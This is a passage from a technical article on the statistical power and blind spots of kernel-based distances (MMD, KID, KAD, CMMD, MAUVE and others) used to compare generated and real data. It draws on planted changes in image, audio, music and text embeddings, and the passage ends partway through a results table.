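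The two changes have almost equal transport distances, 1 and 1.006. Transport distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under the formulas, which keep only the leading terms, their MMD² values differ by a factor of 100. The exact values, about 0.0030 and 0.00003, have almost the same ratio.

The kernel detects a change in total variance, where the whole cloud of embeddings shrinks or spreads, much more easily than a shift of variance from some directions to others. If all 100 variances rise to 1.2, the transport distance is about 0.95, and the formula gives 0.0026 because it squares the trace difference of 20.

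For Gaussian distributions, the noise τ can also be calculated exactly. At σ² = 200 it is about 0.085, and the 5 per cent threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above zero. The table shows roughly how many samples per side the test needs for an even chance of detecting each change, at σ² = 200 and at three narrower bandwidths.

| σ² as a share of the median squared distance | Mean shift | Variance change |
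|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 27,000 | 40,000 |

With a moderately narrower kernel, detecting the variance change takes far fewer samples, and detecting the mean shift takes only a few more. At the narrowest setting, nearly every pair of outputs scores close to zero, so the result depends on the few closest pairs and both changes become very hard to detect. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured a similar pattern on music and audio embeddings.

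The samples contain plenty of information about both changes. An evaluator who knew the direction of the shift, or which coordinates had gained variance, could test for that alone and have an even chance of detecting it with fewer than ten samples per side. The kernel test needs more samples because it spreads its sensitivity over many possible differences.

### Losing power as dimension grows

Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) points out that experiments on high-dimensional data can produce almost any result, depending on how the difference between the two distributions changes as coordinates are added. If the mean moves by 1 in every coordinate, the total shift keeps growing and the test's power hardly falls. If it moves by 1 in the first coordinate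 only, power falls quickly. Earlier papers had used one design or the other without justifying the choice.

Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant. This is the average evidence that one output gives about its source, for an observer who knows both distributions. A mean shift of length 1 between standard Gaussians has a KL divergence of 0.5 in any dimension. (The variance change in the 100-dimensional example has a KL divergence of about 1, so it carries more information than the mean shift, although the kernel at the median bandwidth needs about a hundred times as many samples to detect it.) For a small mean shift in d dimensions, with unit variances, they obtain

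MMD² ≈ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² / [σ²(1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1)].

The median heuristic makes the squared bandwidth σ² proportional to the dimension d, and MMD² then falls as 1/d, the slowest rate any choice of bandwidth gives. If σ grows more slowly than √d, MMD² shrinks exponentially, and if σ grows faster, MMD² shrinks as a higher power of 1/d. In simulations, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth. The median heuristic did best for Gaussian data, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace data tested with a Laplace kernel.

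Reddi and colleagues show by simulation that kernel tests can lose power in high dimension. They explain that estimating the MMD accurately is not enough, because the MMD may itself shrink towards zero. They derive this shrinkage mathematically but leave a general proof of the power loss open. Some researchers had expected the tests to hold up because the known bound on the error of the MMD estimate does not depend on dimension.

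Yan and Zhang provide much of the missing theory for kernels that depend on distance and whose squared bandwidth grows in proportion to the dimension d. Under their assumptions, the noise also shrinks with dimension, as 1/(n√d). The signal-to-noise ratio for a mean shift of fixed length is therefore proportional to n/√d, and multiplying the number of embedding coordinates by 100 requires about 10 times as many samples to keep the same ratio.

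They also prove which differences can be detected as dimension and sample size grow together. In the table, "total variance" is the sum of the variances of all coordinates.

| If the sample size grows more slowly than | The test mainly detects differences in |
|---|---|
| d^(1/2) | means and total variance |
| d^(3/2) | means and covariances |
| d^(7/2) | the first four moments |

This happens because distances become nearly equal in high dimension. In the 100-dimensional example, the squared distance between two draws is about 200, give or take 28. Over that narrow range, the Gaussian kernel is almost a linear function of the squared distance, and an exactly linear kernel would detect only differences in means. Differences in covariances and higher moments affect the result only through the kernel's slight curvature, so detecting them takes more samples.

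For the 2,048 coordinates of an Inception embedding, the three powers are about 45, 93,000 and 390 billion. They are growth rates with unknown constants, so these numbers are not required sample sizes. The theorems also assume that each output is a linear mixture of independent components and that the variance in any single direction does not grow with d. An embedding would break the second assumption if one common factor, such as image brightness, moved all its coordinates together.

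Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, prove related results for permutation tests based on the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel or the energy distance, which is built from ordinary Euclidean distances. The number of samples is either fixed or grows slowly compared with dimension. Each test's power approaches 1 if the average squared difference in means or the average difference in variances, taken over coordinates, stays away from zero. If the sample grows slowly and the means and total variance agree closely enough, the power is no higher than the false-alarm rate, even when the distributions differ in other ways.

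The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. When the test uses it instead of Euclidean distance, the test's power approaches 1 if the distributions of single coordinates differ by enough on average, whatever form the difference takes. In simulations by Zhu and Shao, only the ℓ1 test had useful power when some coordinates were normal in one sample and took only the values −1 and 1 in the other, with the same mean and variance.

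This reverses the ranking by population values. In population, the ℓ1 distance is exactly zero whenever every coordinate has the same distribution under P and Q, so it misses some differences that the Gaussian kernel detects. With few samples in high dimension, the ℓ1 distance can still be the better test. However, neither has reliable power when each coordinate has the same distribution under P and Q and only the way the coordinates combine differs, as with the letters in the two-letter models.

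### Errors that affect a few outputs

So far the changes have affected every output. Many faults affect only a few, such as one answer in a hundred that contains a dangerous instruction. Suppose a model matches the reference P except that a fraction ε of its outputs come from a distribution B of bad ones:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εB.

The average feature vector of Q is the same mixture of the averages for P and B. Subtracting the average for P leaves ε times the difference between B and P, and since MMD² is a squared distance,

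MMD²(P, Q) = ε² · MMD²(P, B).

If a fraction ε of a model's outputs are bad, MMD² is exactly ε² times what it would be if every output were bad. This holds for every kernel with a defined MMD. A fault in 1 per cent of outputs therefore produces one ten-thousandth of the full MMD². If the kernel scores identical items 1 and never goes below zero, as with the Gaussian, the full MMD² is at most 2, so a 1 per cent fault contributes at most 0.0002. If most of the noise comes from ordinary variation among good outputs, the number of samples needed to detect the fault grows as 1/ε².

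A detector that flags every bad output and no good ones needs far fewer outputs. The chance that n outputs include at least one bad one is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at n = 299 when ε is 0.01. The number needed grows only as 1/ε, so it is about 3,000 when ε is 0.001.

In the 100-dimensional example, suppose 1 per cent of outputs lie eight standard deviations from the rest in one direction, far enough for a simple cutoff to separate them almost perfectly. With the median bandwidth, MMD²(P, B) is about 0.18, so MMD²(P, Q) is about 0.000018. The kernel test needs roughly 20,000 samples per side for a 95 per cent chance of detection, compared with about 300 for the cutoff.

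The comparison favours the detector because it ignores the detector's mistakes and the need to know which fault to look for before building it. A kernel test can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated. But for a known, serious and rare fault, searching individual outputs is much more efficient than using a distribution-level score.

### Choosing a kernel for its power

In *Kernel Choice and Classifiability*, Sriperumbudur and colleagues propose an early remedy, which is to take the maximum MMD over all Gaussian bandwidths, since the MMD goes to zero at very small and very large bandwidths. They prove that this maximum can be estimated consistently. However, the maximum depends on how the kernels are scaled. If each Gaussian is divided by its total area, as is usual for probability densities, the narrowest kernel in the family always gives the largest MMD, whatever the data. The maximum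 also does not account for noise, so the kernel it selects may not have the highest power.

*Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), by Danica Sutherland and colleagues, replaces the raw value with the ratio from the power formula. The evaluator splits the data, adjusts the kernel on one part to maximise the estimated MMD²/s, and runs the permutation test with that kernel on the other part. The split is necessary because a kernel tuned to a sample also fits that sample's random variation. Testing on the same data, with shuffles that leave the tuned kernel fixed, would produce too many false alarms.

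Tuning the kernel leaves less data for the test. If an evaluator has 780 samples per side and tunes on half of them, 390 are left. For a faint difference, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the test sample size n, so the new kernel must double MMD²/τ to make up for the smaller sample.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to neural networks in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*. Their kernel has the form

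k(x, y) = [(1 − a) · g(φ(x), φ(y)) + a] · q(x, y),

where φ is a network trained to maximise the power ratio, g is a Gaussian kernel on the network's features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If φ gives two different inputs the same features, q still tells them apart, so the kernel stays characteristic. In an evaluation that starts from embeddings, the inputs are the embeddings, and no training of φ can bring back what the encoder discarded. Training a kernel during an evaluation is also a different matter from training it against a generator that is itself changing.

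A learned kernel can in principle remove much of the extra sample size needed to detect rare errors. If training produced a kernel with a single feature, equal to 1 for bad outputs and 0 for good ones, MMD² would still be only ε², but good outputs would no longer add noise, and τ would fall in proportion to ε. The required sample would then grow as 1/ε, as it does for the perfect detector. Such a kernel is hard to learn, because a training set of 300 outputs with a 1 per cent fault rate contains about three bad examples.

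### Combining many kernels

Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, avoid the split by testing with a whole collection of kernels on all the data. Their method, MMDAgg, has to account for the extra chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction would divide the level by the number of kernels, so that each of 20 kernels would run at level 0.0025. That is stricter than necessary, because kernels with similar bandwidths tend to give false alarms on the same samples. MMDAgg estimates the right correction from the data:

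1. Compute MMD² with every kernel, for the true division of the pooled outputs and for many random shuffles.
2. Choose a trial level and use the shuffles to set each kernel's threshold at that level. Optional weights can give some kernels a larger share of the false-alarm allowance.
3. On a second set of shuffles, count how often at least one kernel exceeds its threshold.
4. Adjust the trial level until this happens as often as possible without exceeding the overall level, usually 5 per cent.
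5. Declare a difference if any kernel exceeds its final threshold on the true division.

The limit on false alarms holds at any sample size. Each kernel still has a stricter threshold than it would alone, so an evaluator who knew the best kernel in advance would do better to use only that one. The collection must also include a kernel suited to the difference, and adding more bandwidths of the same type may not provide one. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran MMDAgg with its default settings, which combine Gaussian and Laplace kernels, it took about 16 times as long as a test with one kernel.

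When outputs are easy to generate and reference data are plentiful, a simpler option is to use more samples. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2008) describes an estimate whose computing time grows in proportion to the sample size, rather than to its square as with the standard estimate. It extracts less information from each output, but it can process many more outputs with the same amount of computation, so it may have higher statistical power.

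## What planted changes show in image, audio and music embeddings

The theorems on limited samples contain unknown constants and rest on assumptions that real embeddings may violate, so an evaluator can't use them to work out what a particular measure will miss with, say, 780 songs. The evaluator can find out by planting known changes in real data and checking which ones the measure detects.

### An early case from graph generators

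O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, used this approach on models that generate graphs, networks of points joined by links, such as molecules. People can't judge a graph by eye as they judge a photograph, so researchers relied on MMD. They summarised each graph as a histogram, such as one of the number of links at each point, and applied a kernel to the histograms. The developers of three popular generators each used a different kernel in their evaluations and fixed the bandwidth without saying how they chose it.

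O'Bray and colleagues ran all three generators and scored the results with many kernels and bandwidths. On one dataset, each generator ranked first under some combination of bandwidth and number of histogram bins. In another comparison, one generator clearly ranked first at the bandwidths where the scores differed most, but another ranked first at the published bandwidth.

They then added or removed links at random in growing numbers. A useful distance should grow with the damage, but under many settings MMD stayed almost flat until the damage was extreme, and under some it fell. The histogram can also hide differences between graphs. One common histogram, which records how many of each point's neighbours are linked to each other, is the same for a fully connected graph and for several separate, fully connected clusters, so no kernel applied to it can tell them apart.

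They advise first choosing the kernel and bandwidth whose scores follow the planted damage most closely, and only then scoring generators. Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, later replaced the histogram summaries with features from an untrained neural network. *Graph Generative Models Evaluation with Masked Autoencoder* (2025) recommends using several learned representations.

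### Three changes of matched size

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski apply the same idea to neural embeddings of music, audio and images.

| Data | Encoder | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 23,636 folk tunes in notation | CLaMP 2 | 768 |
| 1,999 audio clips in eight genres | VGGish | 128 |
| the same audio clips | PANNs | 2,048 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Inception | 2,048 |
| STL-10 photographs | Inception | 2,048 |

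The tests cover the default kernels of two measures, KID and the Kernel Audio Distance (KAD). KID uses a cubic kernel, and KAD uses a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes KAD as the unbiased MMD² estimate applied to audio embeddings.

Each run draws two separate samples of 780 items from the same data, the size of the smallest genre subset in their music collections, and changes one of them. If r is the radius of the cloud (the square root of its total variance), the three main changes are:

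- **Mean shift.** Every point moves by 0.1r in the same random direction.
- **Contraction.** Every point moves 10 per cent of the way towards the mean.
- **Rotation.** The cloud turns slightly about its mean. The mean, the total variance and the lengths of the cloud's axes stay the same, but the axes point in new directions.

The shift and the contraction both have a transport distance of exactly 0.1r. For the rotation, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compute a lower bound on this distance that is 1.07 to 1.37 times the distance of the shift, so the rotated cloud is at least as far from the original as the shifted one. The table gives the number of detections in 20 runs, as a range over the five spaces.

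| Change | KAD's Gaussian kernel | KID's cubic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 20 | 20 |
| Contraction | 20 | 0 to 6 |
| Rotation | 1 to 4 | 0 to 3 |

On unaltered samples, the tests gave up to 3 false alarms in 20 runs, so the counts for rotation are hardly above chance. The reported scores show the same pattern: the shift moved KID and KAD by about 9 to 29 standard deviations of the variation between random halves of the reference data, while an exactly matched rotation moved both by less than one. The contraction moved KAD by 6 to 20 standard deviations and KID by about one at most.

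KAD's results fit the earlier expansion for wide Gaussian kernels, in which means count for far more than covariances.

KID's difficulty detecting contraction matters because generators do lose variety. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) compared generated images with real test images on several standard datasets and found that the real images consistently had higher diversity scores. A generator can lose variety without its outputs shrinking evenly towards one mean, so Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also divided each dataset into ten clusters and shrank every cluster towards its own centre. KAD's kernel detected this change in at least 19 of 20 runs in every space, while KID's kernel detected it in at most 2.

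### Restoring sensitivity to rotations

For music and audio, a narrower Gaussian is enough to detect the rotation. With σ² set to 0.05 times the median squared distance, the test detected it in all 20 runs in all three spaces. But the Gaussian can also be too narrow. At 0.01 times the median squared distance, the test missed even the mean shift in at least 16 of 20 runs.

On the CIFAR-10 embeddings, the best single Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. A Laplace kernel on ℓ1 distances detected it in 20 of 20, but the same formula with Euclidean distance detected it in only 5. Zhu and Shao proved that ℓ1 tests respond to differences in the distributions of single coordinates, which may explain this result. Inception's coordinates are never negative, and a rotation mixes them, which changes the shape of each coordinate's distribution. The advantage disappeared when Radzikowski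 and Modrzejewski replaced the coordinates with the leading principal components, which are already mixtures of coordinates.

MMDAgg, whose default collection includes Laplace kernels, detected the rotation in at least 90 per cent of runs in every space. With only Gaussian kernels, it detected the rotation in 5 of 20 runs on CIFAR-10, down from all 20.

More samples also help KAD's kernel. The next table covers CIFAR-10 and uses a slightly weaker rotation, whose transport bound equals the distance of the mean shift.

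| Samples per side | KAD's kernel | KID's kernel | Narrow Gaussian (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

KAD's kernel fails to detect the rotation with 780 samples but detects it with 10,000. An image dataset can supply that many, but a single genre of notated music often can't. KID's kernel did not reliably detect the rotation even with 20,000 samples, though five runs are too few to show whether its power was starting to rise.

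The Fréchet distance, run as a permutation test, detected the rotation better than either default kernel. It succeeded in all 20 runs in both the CLaMP 2 and VGGish spaces. With only 390 samples per side, it succeeded in 10 of 20 runs in the PANNs space and 16 of 20 in the CIFAR-10 space.

Simple properties of the embedding, such as its effective dimension (roughly the number of directions that share most of the variance), also don't predict which kernel will work. KAD's kernel detected the rotation in 20 of 20 runs for a sixth encoder with an effective dimension of about 11, but in 4 of 20 on Inception embeddings cut down to an effective dimension of about 13.

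### Missing modes, outliers and copies

A generator can also leave out part of the reference. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed half of the largest of the ten clusters. This shifted the mean, which is how both default kernels detected the loss. After they moved the mean back, neither kernel detected it in more than 8 per cent of runs on music and audio.

The first results for other kernels were misleading. To keep the sample size constant after removing a mode, the experimenters had drawn again from the remaining points, so 8 to 10 per cent of the sample consisted of duplicates. The narrow Gaussian and MMDAgg rejected in every run, but they also did so when the sample contained duplicates and no mode was missing. When fresh items replaced the duplicates, MMDAgg detected the missing mode in 50 of 50 runs for PANNs, 24 of 50 for CLaMP 2 and none of 20 for VGGish.

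The hardest case was the cluster whose partial removal moved the mean least. With half of it gone, the two default kernels, the narrow Gaussian and MMDAgg each detected the loss in at most 7 of 50 runs in each of the five spaces. The Fréchet test detected it in 1 to 4 of 20 runs, and a test based on how each sample's points fall among the other's nearest neighbours detected it in at most 2. None of these rates is clearly above the false-alarm rate.

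Rare faults were just as hard to find. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski displaced 2 per cent of the folk-tune embeddings, no configuration detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs. This agrees with the rule that MMD² shrinks with the square of the fraction of bad outputs.

Copying reference items into a sample lowers the distance between the two samples instead of raising it. When copies made up 10 per cent of one sample, the narrow Gaussian's score fell by 6 to 8 standard deviations and the score of KAD's kernel fell by less than one. MMDAgg tests only for unusually large distances, so it rejected in only 5 of 360 runs across all the copying experiments.

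### Testing for spread directly

Chen confirms KID's weakness on simulated Gaussian data with 100 dimensions. With 100 samples per side, KID's power stayed below 0.25 for contractions of 5 to 25 per cent. With 1,000 samples and a 5 per cent contraction, KID's power was 0.083 and FID's was 0.75.

FID can also rank contractions in the wrong order. Chen compared mildly and severely contracted CIFAR-10 embeddings in 100 pairs, with 200 samples on each side, and FID gave the severe contraction the worse score in only 27 pairs. This is probably because sampling error raises FID less when the samples are less spread out.

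MMD² detects contraction poorly because it subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples, which cancels most of the increase in similarity within the contracted sample. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, with σ² = 200, suppose Q is P contracted by 10 per cent. The average similarity is 0.608 within P, 0.668 within Q and 0.637 between them. The between-sample average is almost exactly halfway between the other two, so MMD² is only 0.0014, while the two within-sample averages differ by 0.060. With 100 samples per side, MMD² is about 1.7 standard deviations above its noise, which gives roughly an even chance of detection. The difference between the within-sample averages is about 8 standard deviations above its noise.

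Chen's test, called ZID, uses both quantities:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of items in three ways: with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, with one at 0.175 times that bandwidth, and with a graph that joins each item to its nearest neighbours and weights them by rank.
2. For each of the three, compute a weighted sum of the two within-sample similarities, which for the Gaussian kernels is equivalent to MMD², and the difference between them.
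3. Measure how many standard deviations each of the six results lies from its average over shuffled labels, and convert this to a tail probability with the normal distribution.
4. Sort the six probabilities, multiply the i-th smallest by 6/i, and take the smallest product, or 1 if that is lower. The score is minus its logarithm, so one strong result is enough for a high score.
5. Repeat the whole calculation on shuffled labels to get a p-value.

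The sign of the difference also shows whether the generated sample is too concentrated or too spread out. FID and KID can't show this, because swapping the two samples doesn't change their values.

FID scores the two-peaked embeddings like real photographs, but ZID detected the difference in all 20 runs with 2,000 samples per side. Its median score was 84.3, compared with 0.32 for two sets of real photographs. Chen also planted eight kinds of change in CIFAR-10 embeddings reduced to 128 coordinates, including changes to the mean, spread, correlations and skewness. With 200 samples per side, ZID had a power of at least 0.70 for all eight changes. Each of the twelve existing measures had a power of 0.08 or less for at least one change.

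Specialised measures still did best on the changes they suited. KID was the best of the existing measures on mean shifts, with a power of 0.89, and FID on linear correlations, with 0.87. Chen designed ZID and also chose the eight changes, so ZID's advantage could be smaller on others.

### A Gaussian kernel that mostly compares means

An evaluator can also change the encoder and the distance together. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a metric for images, CMMD, that does this. CMMD replaces Inception with CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million captioned images, and replaces the Fréchet distance with MMD² using a Gaussian kernel. The kernel's bandwidth is fixed at σ = 10, and the result is multiplied by 1,000 to make it readable.

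Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) supported their choice of kernel with a two-dimensional example. They compared a single Gaussian cloud with a mixture of four clouds that move apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed. The Fréchet distance stays at zero throughout, while MMD rises steadily. Their *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* adds that a Gaussian kernel covers moments of every order.

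That is true of the population value, but the bandwidth makes the higher moments almost irrelevant. The supplement states that CLIP embeddings have length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2x·y, which is at most 4, so with σ = 10 every kernel score lies between 0.98 and 1. The kernel becomes

k(x, y) = e^(−0.01) · exp(x·y/100).

Expanding the exponential, as for the cubic kernel, gives

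CMMD ≈ 9.9‖ΔM₁‖² + 0.05‖ΔM₂‖²,

where ΔM₁ is the difference in means and ΔM₂ the difference in the averages of all products of two coordinates. For vectors of length 1, ‖ΔM₂‖² can't exceed 2, so the second term is at most 0.1. All higher moments together add less than 0.001. A mixture like the one in the two-dimensional example, built from CLIP embeddings with a matching mean and covariance, would therefore score almost zero.

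The supplement uses the formula exp(−‖x − y‖²), which has a bandwidth of about 0.7, to explain the kernel's richness. At that bandwidth, the first three moments do get similar weights. Jayasumana and colleagues also report that the bandwidth had little effect on the overall trends. This is expected with wide bandwidths on unit vectors, where doubling σ divides nearly every score by four and leaves their order unchanged.

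A comparison of means can still be useful if the encoder places faulty images away from good ones. Jayasumana and colleagues converted pictures from the generator Muse into grids of discrete codes, replaced each code at random with probability 0.2, and turned the codes back into pictures. The pictures were visibly worse, yet FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Since the second-moment term can't exceed 0.1, at least 0.37 of the 0.47 rise in CMMD came from a shift in the mean CLIP embedding.

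The kernel's sensitivity to higher moments therefore contributes little to CMMD's success here, and the choice of encoder probably matters more. The encoder, CLIP, also limits where CMMD applies. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, argues that CLIP is a doubtful choice for medical images because it was trained on natural ones.

### Real generators and the limits of planted changes

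Real generators were much easier to detect than the planted rotations. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran ten comparisons, some with two encoders. Most compared a generator with real data, including the audio generators MusicGen and Stable Audio and an image diffusion model, and a few compared models or sampling settings with each other. With 780 samples per side, both default kernels and MMDAgg detected the difference in every run. The narrow Gaussian did too, except when piano music was compared with a model's continuations of it, where it failed in all 20 runs. In four generator comparisons that they converted to reported units, KID and KAD were 48 to 744 standard deviations from the reference.

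Part of the reason is that real generators also shift the mean. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski subtracted each sample's own mean, KID's kernel no longer rejected the image model in any of 20 runs, but the narrow Gaussian still rejected it in all 20. This test is only a rough indication, because the subtraction removes the mean difference from the true split but not from the shuffled ones, which makes rejection less likely.

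In these comparisons, the choice of kernel hardly mattered for detecting whether a generator differs from its data. It did change how two generators ranked, and the results do not show which ranking is right. With VGGish embeddings, KAD's kernel put Stable Audio closer to the real music than MusicGen in 19 of 20 subsamples, while the narrow Gaussian put MusicGen closer in all 20. With PANNs embeddings, both default kernels put Stable Audio closer in every subsample, while the narrow Gaussian put each generator closer in half of them.

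A measure's ability to detect planted changes can't settle it either. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski changed the embedding vectors directly, and there may be no recordings or photographs whose embeddings form the rotated cloud. They describe the changes as controlled probes, not models of particular generator failures. Planted errors in actual outputs, such as Muse's scrambled codes, avoid this problem but cover only the faults the experimenter thought of.

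Matching by transport distance has a similar limit. It makes the changes equally large in the embedding, but a listener might find one obvious and another inaudible. A highly sensitive test can also respond to something trivial, such as the order in which files are stored. One of Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's music collections was stored in genre order. When they used its first half as the reference, every configuration rejected the null hypothesis in all 20 runs.

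## What planted errors show in measures of generated text

With text, an experimenter can plant an error in the output itself instead of altering its embedding. For example, they can reverse a claim or swap two sentences, then check whether the score changes.

### How three text measures work

MAUVE compares how human and model texts spread over a set of clusters. The usual recipe has six steps.

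1. Feed every text to a language model and keep its internal state at the last token. The default model is GPT-2-large, from 2019.
2. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most.
3. Pool the human and model vectors and sort them into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres. K is usually a tenth of the number of model texts, so an average cluster holds about 20 texts, human and model together.
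4. Record the share of human texts and the share of model texts in each cluster. These two histograms are P and Q.
5. For a series of weights λ between 0 and 1, mix the histograms into M = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and plot the point with coordinates exp(−5·KL(P‖M)) and exp(−5·KL(Q‖M)), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
6. Take the area under the curve through these points.

Identical histograms score 1. If the two histograms have no cluster in common, the area is about 0.004.

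The Fréchet-BERT distance applies the FID formula to vectors from BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so 500 texts are too few to estimate their full covariance. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes this distance and MAUVE as corpus-level measures, which it describes as much coarser than scores for single texts.

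A third option is MMD with a Gaussian kernel on sentence embeddings. Liu and colleagues test a version that uses MiniLM, a small general-purpose encoder whose embeddings have 384 coordinates. This version resets the kernel's bandwidth to the median distance for each pair of collections, so scores from different comparisons are not on quite the same scale.

All three recipes leave the evaluator to choose the encoder and how to get one vector from many tokens, such as by taking the last token's state or averaging over all tokens (mean pooling). *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* reports that MAUVE works with many kinds of language-model embedding but does poorly with kernels that count shared runs of words. Text length also affects the score. When Liu and colleagues cut texts at 512 tokens instead of 384, the MAUVE score of one generator fell from 0.73 to 0.06, while the score of held-out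 human text stayed at about 0.95.

### What MAUVE's clusters ignore

He, Zhang and colleagues had already exposed gaps in MAUVE in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022). They took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens and used half as the reference. In each of the other 1,000, they replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones at the start, middle or end. They then computed MAUVE with three encoders.

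| Position of the random tokens | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |

With GPT-2, ten nonsense tokens at the start of a text hardly change the score, but ten at the end lower it almost to the minimum, which means that the damaged and intact texts share almost no clusters. He and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's attention, which falls mostly on the tokens just before the current one, so the last token's state contains little information about the opening.

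A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the early errors almost surely change GPT-2's state at the last token, but the change is usually too small to move the text into another cluster.

He and colleagues also swapped sentences within paragraphs, always leaving the last sentence in place. MAUVE penalised this when it used ELECTRA, but not when it used GPT-2 or RoBERTa. ELECTRA was trained to detect replaced words, which He and colleagues suggest makes it sensitive to errors. MAUVE with ELECTRA also penalised small errors, namely missing articles and prepositions, more drastically than other metrics did.

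Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, examined what the clustering step discards. The cluster of a text follows from the text, so the divergence between two distributions of texts splits into two parts:

KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + KL(texts within clusters)

MAUVE's histograms contain only the first part. Neither part can be negative, so the cluster divergence is a lower bound on the full one.

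Pimentel and colleagues tested which differences MAUVE misses by taking 5,000 human-written web texts, using half as the reference and altering the other half. They encoded the texts with GPT-2 XL and grouped them into clusters.

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. The clusters placed this broken English closer to human text than they placed the fluent output of GPT-2 XL.
- Cutting each text to a third of its length had more effect than removing the articles.
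- Exchanging the first halves of texts at random, so that each text changed subject midway, raised the divergence noticeably.
- Removing all common function words, or shuffling all the words, made the texts look utterly different from the reference.

Pimentel and colleagues repeated the test with five divergences, including the one in MAUVE, and all five ranked the alterations in the same order. The choice of clusters and encoder seems to matter more than the formula that compares the histograms. They suggest that ignoring articles such as "the" may even help when the models under evaluation already write grammatical text, though it also lets a developer game the score.

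### Nine planted errors and a harmless paraphrase

A measure can pass tests like these by reacting to any change, so Liu and colleagues compare each planted error with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. They use this comparison to test CHORD, a new measure designed to detect incoherent text.

CHORD wraps each passage in a prompt that ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:". Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, processes the prompt without answering it. CHORD represents the passage by the last token's state at the third-to-last layer, a vector of 5,120 numbers. It then computes MMD² with a Gaussian kernel. The kernel's bandwidth is fixed for all comparisons at the median distance within a separate set of human texts.

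The test starts from 500 human-written passages of 100 to 400 words, taken from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, plants four kinds of error by rewriting one, two or three sentences per passage:

- **Contradiction.** The new sentence conflicts with one that stays in the passage.
- **Causal reversal.** Cause and effect change places.
- **Broken transition.** The new sentence is fluent but does not follow from what came before. In one example, a remark about a suicide continues "but the moon is made of green cheese".
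- **Topic drift.** The new sentence wanders off the subject, as when praise of physical education becomes praise of chess strategy.

The same model writes the harmless paraphrases, also one to three sentences per passage. Simple rules produce the other five errors. They reorder sentences, shuffle words within sentences, repeat sentences, replace some sentences with others from unrelated documents, or replace some with sentences from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

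To put the measures on a common scale, Liu and colleagues use their baseline of distances between pairs of human-written samples, here from 200 draws. If these distances have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the null-standardised score of an altered collection at distance s from the reference is

z = (s − μ₀)/σ₀.

With enough passages, even a harmless paraphrase gets a high z, because it does change the text slightly.

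The detection rule therefore uses the difference Δz = z(error) − z(paraphrase), with the most heavily rewritten paraphrases as the baseline. Liu and colleagues resample the 500 passages 200 times, recompute Δz each time, and count an error as detected if the middle 95 per cent of the results is above zero. Both z values use the same μ₀ and σ₀, so Δz is positive exactly when the raw distance is larger for the error than for the paraphrase.

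The table gives z for the most severe version of each error. Bold marks the errors each measure detected. For MAUVE, Liu and colleagues standardise a related summary of the same curve, because the usual score flattens out near zero when differences are large.

| Planted error | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, ELECTRA | Fréchet-BERT | MMD, MiniLM | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | **84.3** |
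| Causal reversal | 23.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | **25.6** |
| Broken transition | 21.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 | **33.3** | **331** |
| Topic drift | 18.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | **4.9** | **79.7** |
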